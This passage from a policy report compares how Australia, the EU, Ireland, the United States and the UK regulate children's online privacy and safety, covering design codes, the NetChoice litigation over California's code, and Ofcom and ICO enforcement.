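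According to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026), the Act's requirements include annual written risk assessments, a way for users to opt out of algorithmic feeds, and proof of age for pornography. The September draft would start the duty 12 months after Royal Assent and, on the same day, repeal the industry codes and standards and the part of the 2021 Act that contained the Expectations. In May, the government had promised in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) that existing codes and standards would be the baseline, so that protection would not fall. Keeping that promise depends on the rules and guidance that ministers and eSafety write during the transition. Without them, a messaging company that had been specifically instructed to look for known abuse images would instead have a general duty whose meaning a court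 might take years to settle.

### An Australian children's privacy code

Australia is regulating children's privacy separately, with an approach much closer to the British model. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act required the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, to write a Children's Online Privacy Code. The OAIC released a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 5 June. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy exposure draft* notes that many of the proposed rules correspond to those in the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code.

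Australia's draft Children's Online Privacy Code would require companies to take reasonable steps to find out a user's age before collecting personal information. By default, they could collect from a child only what is strictly necessary. Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) reports that any secondary use would need consent with a strict time limit, given by a parent if the child is under 15, and that children would gain new rights to have their information destroyed. The code would cover social media, messaging, games, apps and websites that children are likely to use, but not health services.

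Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code has more legal force than its British model. Under the Privacy Act, breaking a registered code is itself an interference with privacy, which the regulator can pursue directly. A company would therefore have less room to argue that a different approach was just as good.

The law requires the OAIC to register the final code by 10 December 2026, and the OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code* still gives that date for the code to be in place. Registration may not immediately change anything for children, because the consultation left open when the rules would start to apply.

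### The European Union's guidelines

In 2022 the European Commission set out to repeat the voluntary approach it had used in 2009. Its strategy for a better internet for kids promised an EU code of conduct on age-appropriate design by 2024, which companies could choose to sign. In 2023 the Commission brought together companies, researchers and children's organisations to draft the code, but they did not finish it on time.

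By then the Commission no longer needed companies to sign up voluntarily. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024, requires platforms that minors can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. It also bans advertising to minors based on profiling and lets the Commission issue guidelines on how to comply. The Commission published a draft in May 2025 and the final guidelines on 14 July.

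The guidelines contain the most detailed version of private by default in this history. Children's accounts should start private, and only people the child has accepted should be able to see their posts or contact them. Other users should not be able to download or screenshot a child's posts. Location, microphone and camera access should start switched off, as should autoplay, read receipts and "streaks", which reward users for sending messages every day. Strangers should not be able to add a child to a group without the child's agreement. Looser settings of this kind had let strangers reach minors on most of the networks the Commission tested in 2011.

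The guidelines treat a typed birth date as an inadequate age check for risky services. They recommend age verification for pornography and gambling, and age estimation for many services with less serious risks. Article 28 does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, and some companies could have read that as permission not to check. The Commission says platforms must still protect children effectively, and it has developed an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are.

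#### What legal weight guidelines have

The Commission's guidelines do not bind platforms, so it cannot fine a company just for departing from them. It has to show that the company broke Article 28 itself, for which the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. If a short-video app left 14-year-olds' profiles public in France, the Commission could use the guidelines as its benchmark, and the company could argue that other measures made the service just as safe. As with the UK Children's Code, a platform that adopts every recommended measure has a strong defence but could still be found in breach.

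The guidelines bind the Commission to some extent. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that when the Commission publishes rules for using its discretion, it cannot ignore them in a particular case without good reason. So the Commission would have trouble penalising a company for doing something the guidelines recommended. But national courts can interpret Article 28 differently, and only the Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

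Guidelines let a regulator become stricter without a new law. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* (2026) observes that the Commission has become stricter about self-declared ages although the underlying rules have not changed. The Commission has provisionally found that Meta broke the Act by relying on self-declared ages to keep out under-13s, and it is investigating Snapchat over a similar issue.

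The Digital Services Act fully harmonises platform rules, so member states cannot add their own duties for platforms. The guidelines may also offer a way around this limit. Slaughter and May describe an approach in which a country bans children below a certain age from using social media but places no duties on platforms. Under the non-binding guidelines, platforms should verify age wherever national law sets a minimum, so the Commission could then enforce that limit under Article 28 and fine platforms that breach it. In May 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said a proposal for an EU-wide "social media delay" could follow that summer, depending on an expert panel's advice.

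### Ireland's binding code

Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Irish rules matter to children in other countries. A 2018 EU directive on audiovisual media requires each member state to make the video-sharing platforms based there protect minors. The directive encourages co-regulation, but Ireland chose to have a regulator write the rules. The Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 created the media commission, Coimisiún na Meán, which adopted a binding Online Safety Code in October 2024.

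The general part of the code applied from November 2024 and the more specific part from 21 July 2025. Platforms must prohibit users from sharing cyberbullying and material that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or dangerous challenges. They must provide parental controls and ways to report harmful videos. A platform that allows pornography or extreme violence must use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it, and a typed birth date is not enough. The maximum fine is €20 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater.

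The code has no rule on private profiles because it follows the directive's list of measures, which covers videos and not contact between users. In December 2023 the commission consulted on turning off, by default, recommendations based on intimate details about a user. It left this measure out of the final code and said the Digital Services Act was the better tool, which disappointed supporters such as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The final code was weaker than the draft, even though no industry group had written it.

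X challenged the code in the Irish High Court in December 2024. The age-check rule mattered to the company because its platform allows pornography. X argued that the commission had gone further than the directive permitted, and that the Digital Services Act had already harmonised the field, leaving no room for Irish rules. Mr Justice Conleth Bradley rejected the case in July 2025. He held that the directive sets minimum standards, gives member states discretion over how to protect children, and works alongside the Digital Services Act. Reddit and Tumblr had lost an earlier case over the commission's decision to classify them as video-sharing platforms.

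The second argument matters beyond X. If full harmonisation had displaced the Irish code, any national code under the directive could have been challenged on the same ground. The judgment protects rules that implement the directive, but it gives less support to a country that wants to impose platform requirements found in neither EU law.

### If industry writes a weak rule

The four instruments below differ in how much a company can gain by drafting badly.

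| Instrument | Who writes the detailed rule | If industry's version is weak | If a company departs from the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian industry codes | Trade associations | The Commissioner can refuse it and write a standard | Direction to comply, then a fine; under a standard, a fine at once |
| Australian children's privacy code | The OAIC | Industry has no draft of its own | A breach of the Privacy Act |
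| EU Article 28 guidelines | The European Commission | A failed voluntary code leaves the legal duty in place | No penalty for that alone, but evidence of a breach |
| Irish Online Safety Code | Coimisiún na Meán | Industry has no draft of its own | A fine |

Australia's system had the strongest safeguard against weak drafting, because the Commissioner could refuse a code and had the staff to write a replacement. The industry associations also knew how to make obligations workable, which helps when one rule has to cover both an email provider and a dating site. The arrangement suited narrow questions, such as whether a service looks for known abuse images. It would be harder to use for recommendations or endless feeds, because companies' revenue depends on those features and the regulator has less evidence about which alternatives would be safer.

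When a regulator writes the rule, companies try to influence it through the consultation and, if that fails, the courts. Ireland's code went through both. Under the September draft of Australia's new duty, the minister can add to the list of harmful design features, decide whether a service counts as social media, and exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users. Because the industry no longer drafts its own code, it will presumably spend more time lobbying the minister.

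## American children's codes and the courts, 1998 to 2026

The United States wrote industry self-policing into statute long before Australia did. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it through a rule that took effect in 2000.

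COPPA leaves large gaps. A company that asks for a birth date and receives a false one usually has no "actual knowledge" that the user is a child, so it has no duties to that child under the Act. The Act does not protect teenagers aged 13 and over, and it sets no default for who can see a profile.

### Industry bodies as COPPA's police

Congress allowed trade bodies and certification firms to write their own guidelines and submit them to the FTC. To win approval, a body must protect children at least as well as the rule does, review each member at least once a year and discipline those that fall short. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the rule. The advertising industry's Children's Advertising Review Unit ran the first approved programme, from 2001. Ofcom wrote the measures that its safe harbour depends on, whereas an American company can join a body that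 writes the guidelines, checks compliance and charges the company fees.

There is little evidence on how well these bodies do the job, and most of it is unfavourable. In 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe, which ran one of the approved programmes, had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised for its privacy seals. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2021 the FTC removed another body, Aristotle, from its list after staff raised concerns that it was not monitoring its members properly. In 2018 Irwin Reyes and other researchers in Berkeley ran more than 5,000 free children's Android apps and recorded what data they sent out. Most potentially broke COPPA, and the researchers could not show that apps certified by these bodies had higher standards than the rest. The test could only flag potential violations and included few certified apps, but a working certification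 scheme should have produced a visible difference.

The FTC revised its rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. Approved bodies, which still depend on fees from the companies they judge, must now publish lists of their members, report complaints and disciplinary action to the FTC in more detail, and periodically explain the technology they use to check members. The published lists should make it easier for researchers to repeat the 2018 comparison.

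### California copies the British code

California went much further in 2022, when its legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the governor signed on 15 September. The Act protects everyone under 18 and covers services "likely to be accessed by children", the phrase the UK Parliament had used. The table compares its main provisions with the UK standards and gives their legal status after the latest ruling.

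| Subject | UK Children's Code | California Act | In California since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Data protection impact assessment | Report on eight factors, including exposure to harmful content, and a plan to reduce the risks | Blocked as compelled speech |
| Age | Certainty appropriate to the risk, or protect all users | Nearly the same | In force |
| Default settings | High privacy unless there is a compelling reason | Nearly the same | In force |
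| Location | Off by default, with a sign during tracking | Off unless strictly necessary, with a sign during tracking | In force |
| Information and tools | Clear language and ways to exercise rights | Nearly the same | In force |
| Harmful uses of data | Barred if detrimental to wellbeing | Barred if the company has reason to know they are "materially detrimental" | Blocked as vague |
| Profiling, sharing and reuse | Restricted unless there is a compelling reason | Restricted, with exceptions for children's "best interests" | Blocked as vague |
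| Manipulative design | No nudges towards weaker privacy | No "dark patterns" that lead children to give up privacy or harm themselves | Blocked as vague |

The two texts are similar, but California's has more legal force. The ICO has to prove a breach of data protection law, whereas California's attorney general can sue over violations of the Act itself, for up to $2,500 per affected child if the violation is negligent and $7,500 if it is intentional. An app that negligently left 100,000 Californian teenagers with weak default settings could face a penalty of $250 million. The ICO had also published pages of guidance under each standard, while the Act left "best interests" and "materially detrimental" undefined and created only a working group to make recommendations.

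### The first injunction and the first appeal

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. Its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) describes the Act as a restriction on speech "styled as a privacy regulation". In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act with a preliminary injunction, which stopped the state from enforcing it while the case continued. She thought every provision NetChoice had challenged would probably fail even the fairly lenient test for rules on commercial speech.

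California appealed, and meanwhile the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. NetChoice's challenge to the California law was a facial one, meaning that it attacked the law as a whole instead of its effect on one company. *Moody* requires a facial challenger to set out everything the law regulates and show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test on 16 August 2024 in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). It sent most of the provisions back to Freeman because she had considered mainly their effect on social media. But it kept the block on the risk assessment requirement, which raised the same problem for every company it covered.

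### Why a risk assessment counted as speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to express an opinion, as well as from being barred from doing so. California argued that the reports concerned data handling, stayed confidential and did not have to be published. The judges replied that a required statement can be compelled speech even if it is made only to the government.

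The court was more concerned about what companies had to write. Each company had to consider whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The state suggested that a company could do this without deciding which content was harmful. The court disagreed, using the state's own example of a student who looks up eating disorders for a school project and is then recommended more material on the subject. It reasoned that the company could not tell whether this was a risk until it had decided which material about eating disorders harms children. The Act then required a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risk before any child used the service. In the court's view, this made companies act as censors for the state.

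The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. They suggested that California could encourage voluntary filters, teach families to use them and enforce existing criminal law. These alternatives rely heavily on end-user tools, and the European testers of 2009 had trouble finding some companies' parental controls. But because strict scrutiny favors the option that restricts speech least, a law can fail even if the alternatives would protect children less. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had pointed out how much speech the law could affect, including news of school shootings, online support groups and a child's own post about a death in the family.

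The Ninth Circuit said a state could define risky data practices and product designs without reference to harmful content. It left open whether it would uphold a reporting requirement limited to features that prolong use or to the collection of sensitive data. The children's risk assessment in Britain's Online Safety Act would be much harder to defend in an American court, because companies must assess how likely children are to encounter particular kinds of harmful content.

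### The second injunction and the 2026 appeal

NetChoice then challenged the definition that determines which services the Act covers. It argued that a company had to examine its content to know whether children were likely to use its service, so the whole Act depended on content. Freeman agreed and blocked the entire Act again on 13 March 2025. Law firm Covington's summary, *District Court Enjoins Enforcement of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025), noted that the reasoning could persuade courts hearing challenges to similar state laws.

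The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026. The Act lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, and any one is enough. Some, such as cartoons or advertisements aimed at children, require looking at content, but others depend on audience figures that many companies already have. California pointed out that children may use ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, and NetChoice had not shown how the Act would affect those apps. The court conceded that surveying every covered service might be unrealistic, but said that NetChoice had chosen to challenge the whole law when it could have sued over the effect on particular members.

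The age rule also survived for now. Freeman had assumed that companies would have to gather sensitive data to estimate ages. The appeal judges noted that California had offered evidence of methods that needed no extra data, and that a company could avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections meant for children. They told her to reconsider the rule with a fuller record.

California lost on data use and dark patterns because the rules were too vague. A law must give fair notice of what it forbids, especially where it may affect speech. The state gave clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. But the judges asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, and found nothing in the Act to show whether these were "materially detrimental". Because the Act referred to "a child", a company with millions of young users might be liable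 for its effect on one of them. The state also borrowed "best interests" from family law, where a judge decides about one child after hearing evidence, whereas a company would have to predict the best interests of all its child users in advance.

Freeman had found in 2025 that NetChoice was unlikely to win its free speech argument against these data and dark pattern rules. EPIC, a privacy group that supported California, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the legislature could therefore remove the vague words and keep the substance. Most of the "best interests" wording appears only in exceptions, so it would be easy to cut. Removing "materially detrimental" would be harder, because the ban on harmful uses of data has little content without it.

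*Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ruling took effect on 3 April 2026 and that many of the law's provisions came into force. IAPP's *Youth privacy in California rises again, kind of* calls the result a draw, with most of the law's substance still blocked. IAPP's assessment is more convincing if the law's main purpose was to limit what companies do with children's data. If the purpose was to change what a 14-year-old's account looks like on the first day, the state won more than it lost.

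The Act's future also depends on an enforcement clause. The original law gave companies that had done their risk assessments 90 days to correct a violation before the state could sue. That clause fell with the assessment requirement. NetChoice says the legislature would not have passed the Act without the clause, and points out that lawmakers added a 45-day period and then extended it to 90 days in the last weeks of the 2022 session. The Ninth Circuit found this inconclusive because lawmakers had changed other parts of the bill at the same time. If Freeman agrees with NetChoice, the surviving provisions could fall too.

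### How other states redrafted

Maryland passed its code in May 2024, before the first appeal ruling. It kept the phrase "best interests of children" but tied it to listed harms, such as physical injury, financial loss and severe psychological harm that a company could reasonably foresee. It also dropped the duty to estimate ages. The law took effect that October, and NetChoice sued in February 2025.

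Vermont and Nebraska enacted codes in 2025, and South Carolina did so in February 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that terms the Ninth Circuit found vague appear in other states' codes and could invite new challenges. EPIC replies that the Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina codes avoid those terms. The warning applies better to Maryland, though the definition in its code gives the state a response to a vagueness challenge that California did not have. Maryland is also outside the Ninth Circuit, so the ruling does not bind courts there.

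Vermont's code requires companies to avoid designs and uses of data that foreseeably cause compulsive use or emotional distress, but the content a child views cannot by itself establish either harm. By default, an adult cannot see a minor's account or posts, message the minor or see the minor's connections unless the minor has allowed that particular adult. These defaults are close to Ofcom's list of anti-grooming settings. They are also much clearer than California's "high level of privacy", which would leave companies room to argue about friends of friends, as social networks could in 2011. Companies have until January 2027 to comply with Vermont's code.

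South Carolina's code took effect as soon as the governor signed it. ZwillGen's *South Carolina Enacts Immediately Effective, Novel AADC* (2026) describes these features:

- Personalisation is off by default for minors, and every user can turn it off.
- Every user, of any age, can hide their connections from everyone else.
- An outside auditor must examine each service every year, including its design features, algorithms and figures on reported harm, and the attorney general publishes the audit.
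- A court can award three times the financial damage, and can hold officers and employees personally liable for wilful violations.

South Carolina's public audit, first due by July 2026, revives a feature of the European tests of 2009 that the UK code lacks. The audit asks mostly for facts about a service, and the Ninth Circuit treated requirements to disclose facts more favorably than requirements to give opinions about harmful content. But South Carolina's code covers only services that are directed at children or know they have users who are minors. This definition is easier to defend, but it repeats COPPA's weakness because a company that avoids learning its users' ages may not be covered. A challenge to the code was before a court in March 2026, with written arguments due into April.

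### The Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has debated a national law since 2022, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The version they reintroduced in 2025 would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to listed harms, such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. It would also give users known to be minors the most protective settings by default. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

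In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. It had removed the duty of care, which senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By mid-November some senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a separate measure, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

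The duty of care in the Senate bill would face some of the same objections as California's risk assessment, because a platform trying to prevent eating disorders would have to decide which posts encourage them. The bill has a better defence, since it ties the duty to design features and does not require a written opinion on harmful content. A court might accept that defence for notifications or endless scrolling but not for recommendations.

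### Product design or speech

The states compare these laws to ordinary product regulation. A rule that location settings must be off by default applies equally to a payment app and a social network, whatever anyone posts there. California has defended another of its laws, SB 976, in the same way. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* describes algorithmic feeds and notifications at all hours as addictive features that companies use to raise profits. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit allowed most of SB 976 to take effect but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default.

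NetChoice replies that a social network's product is largely speech. It regards choosing which posts to recommend as an editorial act, a view that gained considerable support from *Moody*. If a state controls the data a company may use to make those choices, it also influences what people see. Companies afraid of large penalties may remove lawful material for both adults and children. In its statement on the 2024 ruling, *Ninth Circuit Rules for NetChoice*, NetChoice said the California Act would have made companies "roving censors".

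Both descriptions fit some provisions, so the label matters less than whether a company can follow a rule without judging what a post means. An engineer can turn off location sharing without looking at any posts, but deciding whether a feed contains too much material about dieting requires judging what the posts say. The ACLU, which is no ally of the technology industry on privacy, makes a similar distinction. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* supports the block on California's harmful content duties and adds that ordinary privacy protections often do not violate the Constitution.

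A content-neutral default can still fail if it limits how much a child may read or watch. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s. On 27 February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement because NetChoice was likely to win on free speech grounds (Kalau, 2026). A time limit restricts speech reaching the child, including news and messages from friends, whereas a private profile mainly restricts strangers' access to information about the child, and the child can change that setting.

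Courts have recently divided over laws that restrict children's access to online services. In June 2026 a court restored Ohio's requirement that under-16s have parental consent to use social media (ABC News, *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*, 2026). That October the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia and Florida, rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's restrictions (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026) and let Florida enforce its own. In June, however, a judge in Nebraska blocked age verification and parental consent requirements under a separate law from the state's design code (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). Some courts have let states keep children off a service, while another has stopped California from limiting what a service does with their data. Part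 of the reason is drafting, since a law can define an age much more clearly than a child's wellbeing.

American law now includes a requirement that children's settings be private by default, but on a narrower legal basis than in Britain. NetChoice did not challenge California's default-settings rule separately in its second request for an injunction, so the rule took effect when the injunction against the whole Act ended. The Ninth Circuit has never decided whether the rule is constitutional. The rule also contains an exception for settings in children's "best interests", the phrase the judges found too vague in the data rules. NetChoice could challenge the rule on that ground, and California could remove the risk by deleting the exception or by listing the settings it wants, as Vermont did.

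## Fines, blocking orders and other enforcement, 2021 to 2026

An American attorney general who thinks a company has broken a children's code has to sue it. The British and Irish regulators and the European Commission can impose fines themselves, and a company that disagrees has to appeal. These regulators can therefore announce a fine fairly easily, but collecting one can take years.

### Fines under data protection law

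The largest penalties for leaving children's profiles public came from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta and TikTok because both have their EU headquarters in Dublin. In September 2022 it fined Meta €405 million over Instagram. The company had made children's accounts public by default and displayed the email addresses or phone numbers of teenagers who switched to business accounts. A year later the regulator fined TikTok €345 million. In the second half of 2020, TikTok had set children's accounts to public, so even people without a TikTok account could see their videos. It had also let adults link their accounts to a child's without checking that they were the child's parents.

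The Irish regulator's decisions against Meta and TikTok both relied partly on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by default. In 2009 the operator of Arto declared that it left teenagers' profiles public, and evaluators still counted the site as compliant. By 2022 the same choice could bring a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. But both companies went to court, and the regulator cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending.

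The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023. It estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used the app in 2020, against TikTok's own rules, and found that the company had used their data without their parents' consent. The ICO had first proposed a fine of £27 million but dropped a provisional finding about sensitive data. The conduct ended before the Children's Code came into force, so the ICO based its case on the GDPR alone.

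The Data Protection Act restricts the ICO's power to fine companies over data used for journalism or for academic, artistic or literary purposes. In its appeal, TikTok first argued that this restriction applied because its users' videos were artistic. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, rejected this in July 2025. By then, five years after the conduct had ended, the tribunal had not yet considered whether TikTok had broken the law.

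The ICO meanwhile preferred to get companies to change their practices without fining them. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, whose risk assessment for its My AI chatbot had not properly covered users aged 13 to 17. Snap redid the assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The ICO's Children's Code strategy, published in April 2024, gave priority to default privacy and location settings, targeted advertising, recommendation systems and the data of under-13s. The ICO reviewed 34 platforms that year and pressed 11 of them to improve. In March 2025 it opened investigations into TikTok's recommendations to teenagers and into age checks at Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur.

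Two of those investigations ended in fines in February 2026. The ICO fined MediaLab, which owns Imgur, about £250,000. MediaLab had already blocked British users, but the ICO said that leaving the UK did not excuse what it had done before. The ICO fined Reddit more than £14 million for failing to check its users' ages, according to The Independent's *Watchdogs call on big tech to ‘urgently’ do more to protect children* (2026). Reddit said it would appeal and complained that the ICO wanted it to collect more private information about its users, as respondents to the ICO's consultation had also complained in 2019.

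### Information notices, audits and the liability of managers

Ofcom usually starts a case with an information notice, an order to answer questions or hand over documents by a deadline. Failing to respond on time is a breach, and it is much easier to prove than an inadequate age check. Many of Ofcom's penalties therefore include a smaller fine for a late or missing response. Ofcom (2026) fined the pornography company Youngtek Solutions £500,000 for having no age checks and another £100,000 for answering late.

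Ofcom also uses these notices to examine risk assessments, which determine what measures its codes recommend for a service. In spring 2026 it ordered 30 providers to submit more than 70 assessments by the end of July, according to a timeline of the Act by the law firm Reed Smith. In one case, the file-sharing service Pixeldrain responded to Ofcom's questions by revising an assessment that had understated its risks and starting to check uploads against known child abuse images, and Ofcom took no further action.

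In an audit, Ofcom can require a report from an outside expert, called a skilled person, or watch remotely as a company's moderation, recommendation and age-check systems operate. This gives it deeper access than testers had in 2009, when they could see only what a service showed to the fictional children they had created. Linklaters' *The UK’s Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) notes that Ofcom had indicated it would reserve these inspection powers for the most serious cases, but that in May 2026 Ofcom said it was exploring their use on large platforms.

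Managers face prosecution mainly when their company defies Ofcom. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information notice. That manager commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the company complies. A company also commits an offence if Ofcom finds that it has breached certain children's safety duties and it then fails, without a reasonable excuse, to take the steps Ofcom orders. Officers who consented to that failure or caused it by neglect can also be liable, and face up to two years in prison. A manager is not criminally liable just because a child came to harm on the service. In April 2026 the government proposed also making executives liable if their platforms fail to remove intimate images shared without consent.

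The threat probably matters most to companies with staff in Britain. Ofcom refers to some operators only by their website, such as "the provider of fapello.com", and it would struggle to prosecute managers it cannot identify.

### Thirty-one fines and two payments

Ofcom began its work on pornography in January 2025 by writing to hundreds of providers about the coming age-check duties, according to its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). Within days of the July deadline, it opened investigations into sites that had done nothing. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had either introduced age checks or blocked British users, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026).

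The table lists the largest fines for missing age checks up to September 2026, leaving out the extra penalties for unanswered notices.

| Provider | Fine | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| 8579 LLC | £1.35 million | Was still in breach when Ofcom fined it |
| AVS Group | £1 million | Added checks to all 18 of its sites after the fine |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | Added checks before Ofcom's decision |
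| Provider of Xgroovy | £700,000 | Added checks by the day of the fine |
| Provider of Fapello | £600,000 | Blocked British users |
| Youngtek Solutions | £500,000 | Added checks to its four sites |

*Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) attributes Kick's lower fine partly to the checks it had introduced, and 8579 LLC's larger fine to a continuing failure across several sites. Ofcom also threatened 8579 LLC with a further £1,000 for each day it failed to comply. At that rate, the daily penalties would take more than three years to match the original fine.

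In February, Figueiredo (2026) pointed out in *Porn platforms’ UK age-check fines spotlight questions over Ofcom’s transparency* how little public information there was about whether providers were paying their fines. On 6 October Oliver Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, gave the figures in a letter to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed. Every provider in the table owed more than £135,000, so neither of the two can have paid in full.

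AVS Group missed the deadline to pay its £1 million fine but introduced age checks on all its sites, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*. This made sense for the company because the checks ended the breach, and Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site without a continuing breach. Paying the fine would have brought no comparable benefit.

If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Most of the firms it has fined have none. In those cases, Griffiths explained, Ofcom has to find the people and property behind a site, often with the help of foreign police or private specialists, and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Some owners have registered their companies in places that require little public information about them. An American court might also refuse on free speech grounds. The message board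 4chan, which Ofcom has fined over age checks among other failings, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that the regulator's demands violated the First Amendment.

Griffiths said Ofcom had started with smaller services because they posed specific risks to British users. It chose among them partly by how many users they had and whether they were gaining visitors from competitors that had introduced age checks. These cases were also the simplest to prove, because a pornography site that asks for no evidence of age is plainly in breach, whereas a case against a large social network depends on whether its method is good enough.

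The fines have continued since the letter. The latest, reported on 30 November in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies* (Ferguson, 2026), brought the total to nearly £8 million. They include £285,000 for the provider of Porntrex. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the start of that investigation to November 2025, so the case took about a year.

### Blocking orders

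Losing its British visitors is a more credible threat than a fine to an overseas site that will never pay. A court can impose a business disruption measure, ordering payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom had threatened 4chan with these measures, and in May 2026 it began preparing an application against an online suicide forum that press reports have linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. It had just fined the forum's provider £950,000 for failing to meet its duties on illegal content and given it ten working days to comply. In summer 2026, Linklaters noted that the deadline had passed without a public update.

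Griffiths suggested five changes to the committee:

- Courts could act against a site that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, for example by lifting a block on British users.
- Ofcom could seek an order over an unpaid fine alone.
- Ofcom could get an interim order in an urgent case when it has grounds to suspect a breach. At present it has to show that a breach is likely, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full order.
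- The law could make clear that an order can extend to copies of a blocked site without another hearing.
- Ofcom could order urgent temporary steps itself, with suitable limits, because going to court is slow.

The change on unpaid fines would fix the weakness that the AVS case exposed, but it would also mean blocking sites that had introduced working age checks. This would inconvenience adults who use those sites lawfully, and some of them, and perhaps some children, would move to sites with no checks. Restricting payments or advertising first would put pressure on the owner with fewer of these side effects. The proposal on copied sites is easier to accept, since a block achieves very little if an operator can escape it by registering a new address.

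### Investigations of larger companies

In 2026 Ofcom turned to better-known services, opening investigations into X, over images of undressed people made with its Grok chatbot, and Telegram, over child abuse material. On 16 July it began investigating how TikTok identifies children. TikTok relies mainly on age inference, which estimates a user's age from behaviour on the platform. Ofcom's guidance does not list this among the methods that can be highly effective. The Record, a news site, quoted TikTok as saying it was in line with "major industry peers" and confident that it met its obligations.

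Pornhub's owner, Aylo, restricted access for most new British visitors in February 2026. In May it began readmitting some of them after Apple built age verification into iPhones and iPads. On 23 September Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Aylo's process is highly effective and whether the company properly assessed children's access before the change (Sugg, 2026, *Ofcom launches investigation into Pornhub owner Aylo over age verification concerns*). Ofcom suspects that Aylo did too little testing.

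Ofcom is not examining how Apple runs its checks, so Aylo remains responsible for a system it did not build. That seems right in principle, because a site should not escape its duty by choosing a poor supplier. But a website may have little ability to test a phone maker's software, and the case should establish how much testing a regulator can reasonably expect of it.

### The commitments of 2026

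Ofcom and the ICO also used publicity. On 12 March 2026 they called on Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to strengthen protections for children, and asked them to explain their plans by the end of April. Ofcom promised to publish what it learned and backed the request with legally binding notices to large platforms about their recommendation systems.

Ofcom and the ICO needed each other because online safety law does not explicitly require platforms to use robust checks to keep out underage children, as Ofcom has admitted (quoted by Slaughter and May). If a network with a minimum age of 13 lets in 10-year-olds, the ICO is mainly responsible for acting, under data protection law.

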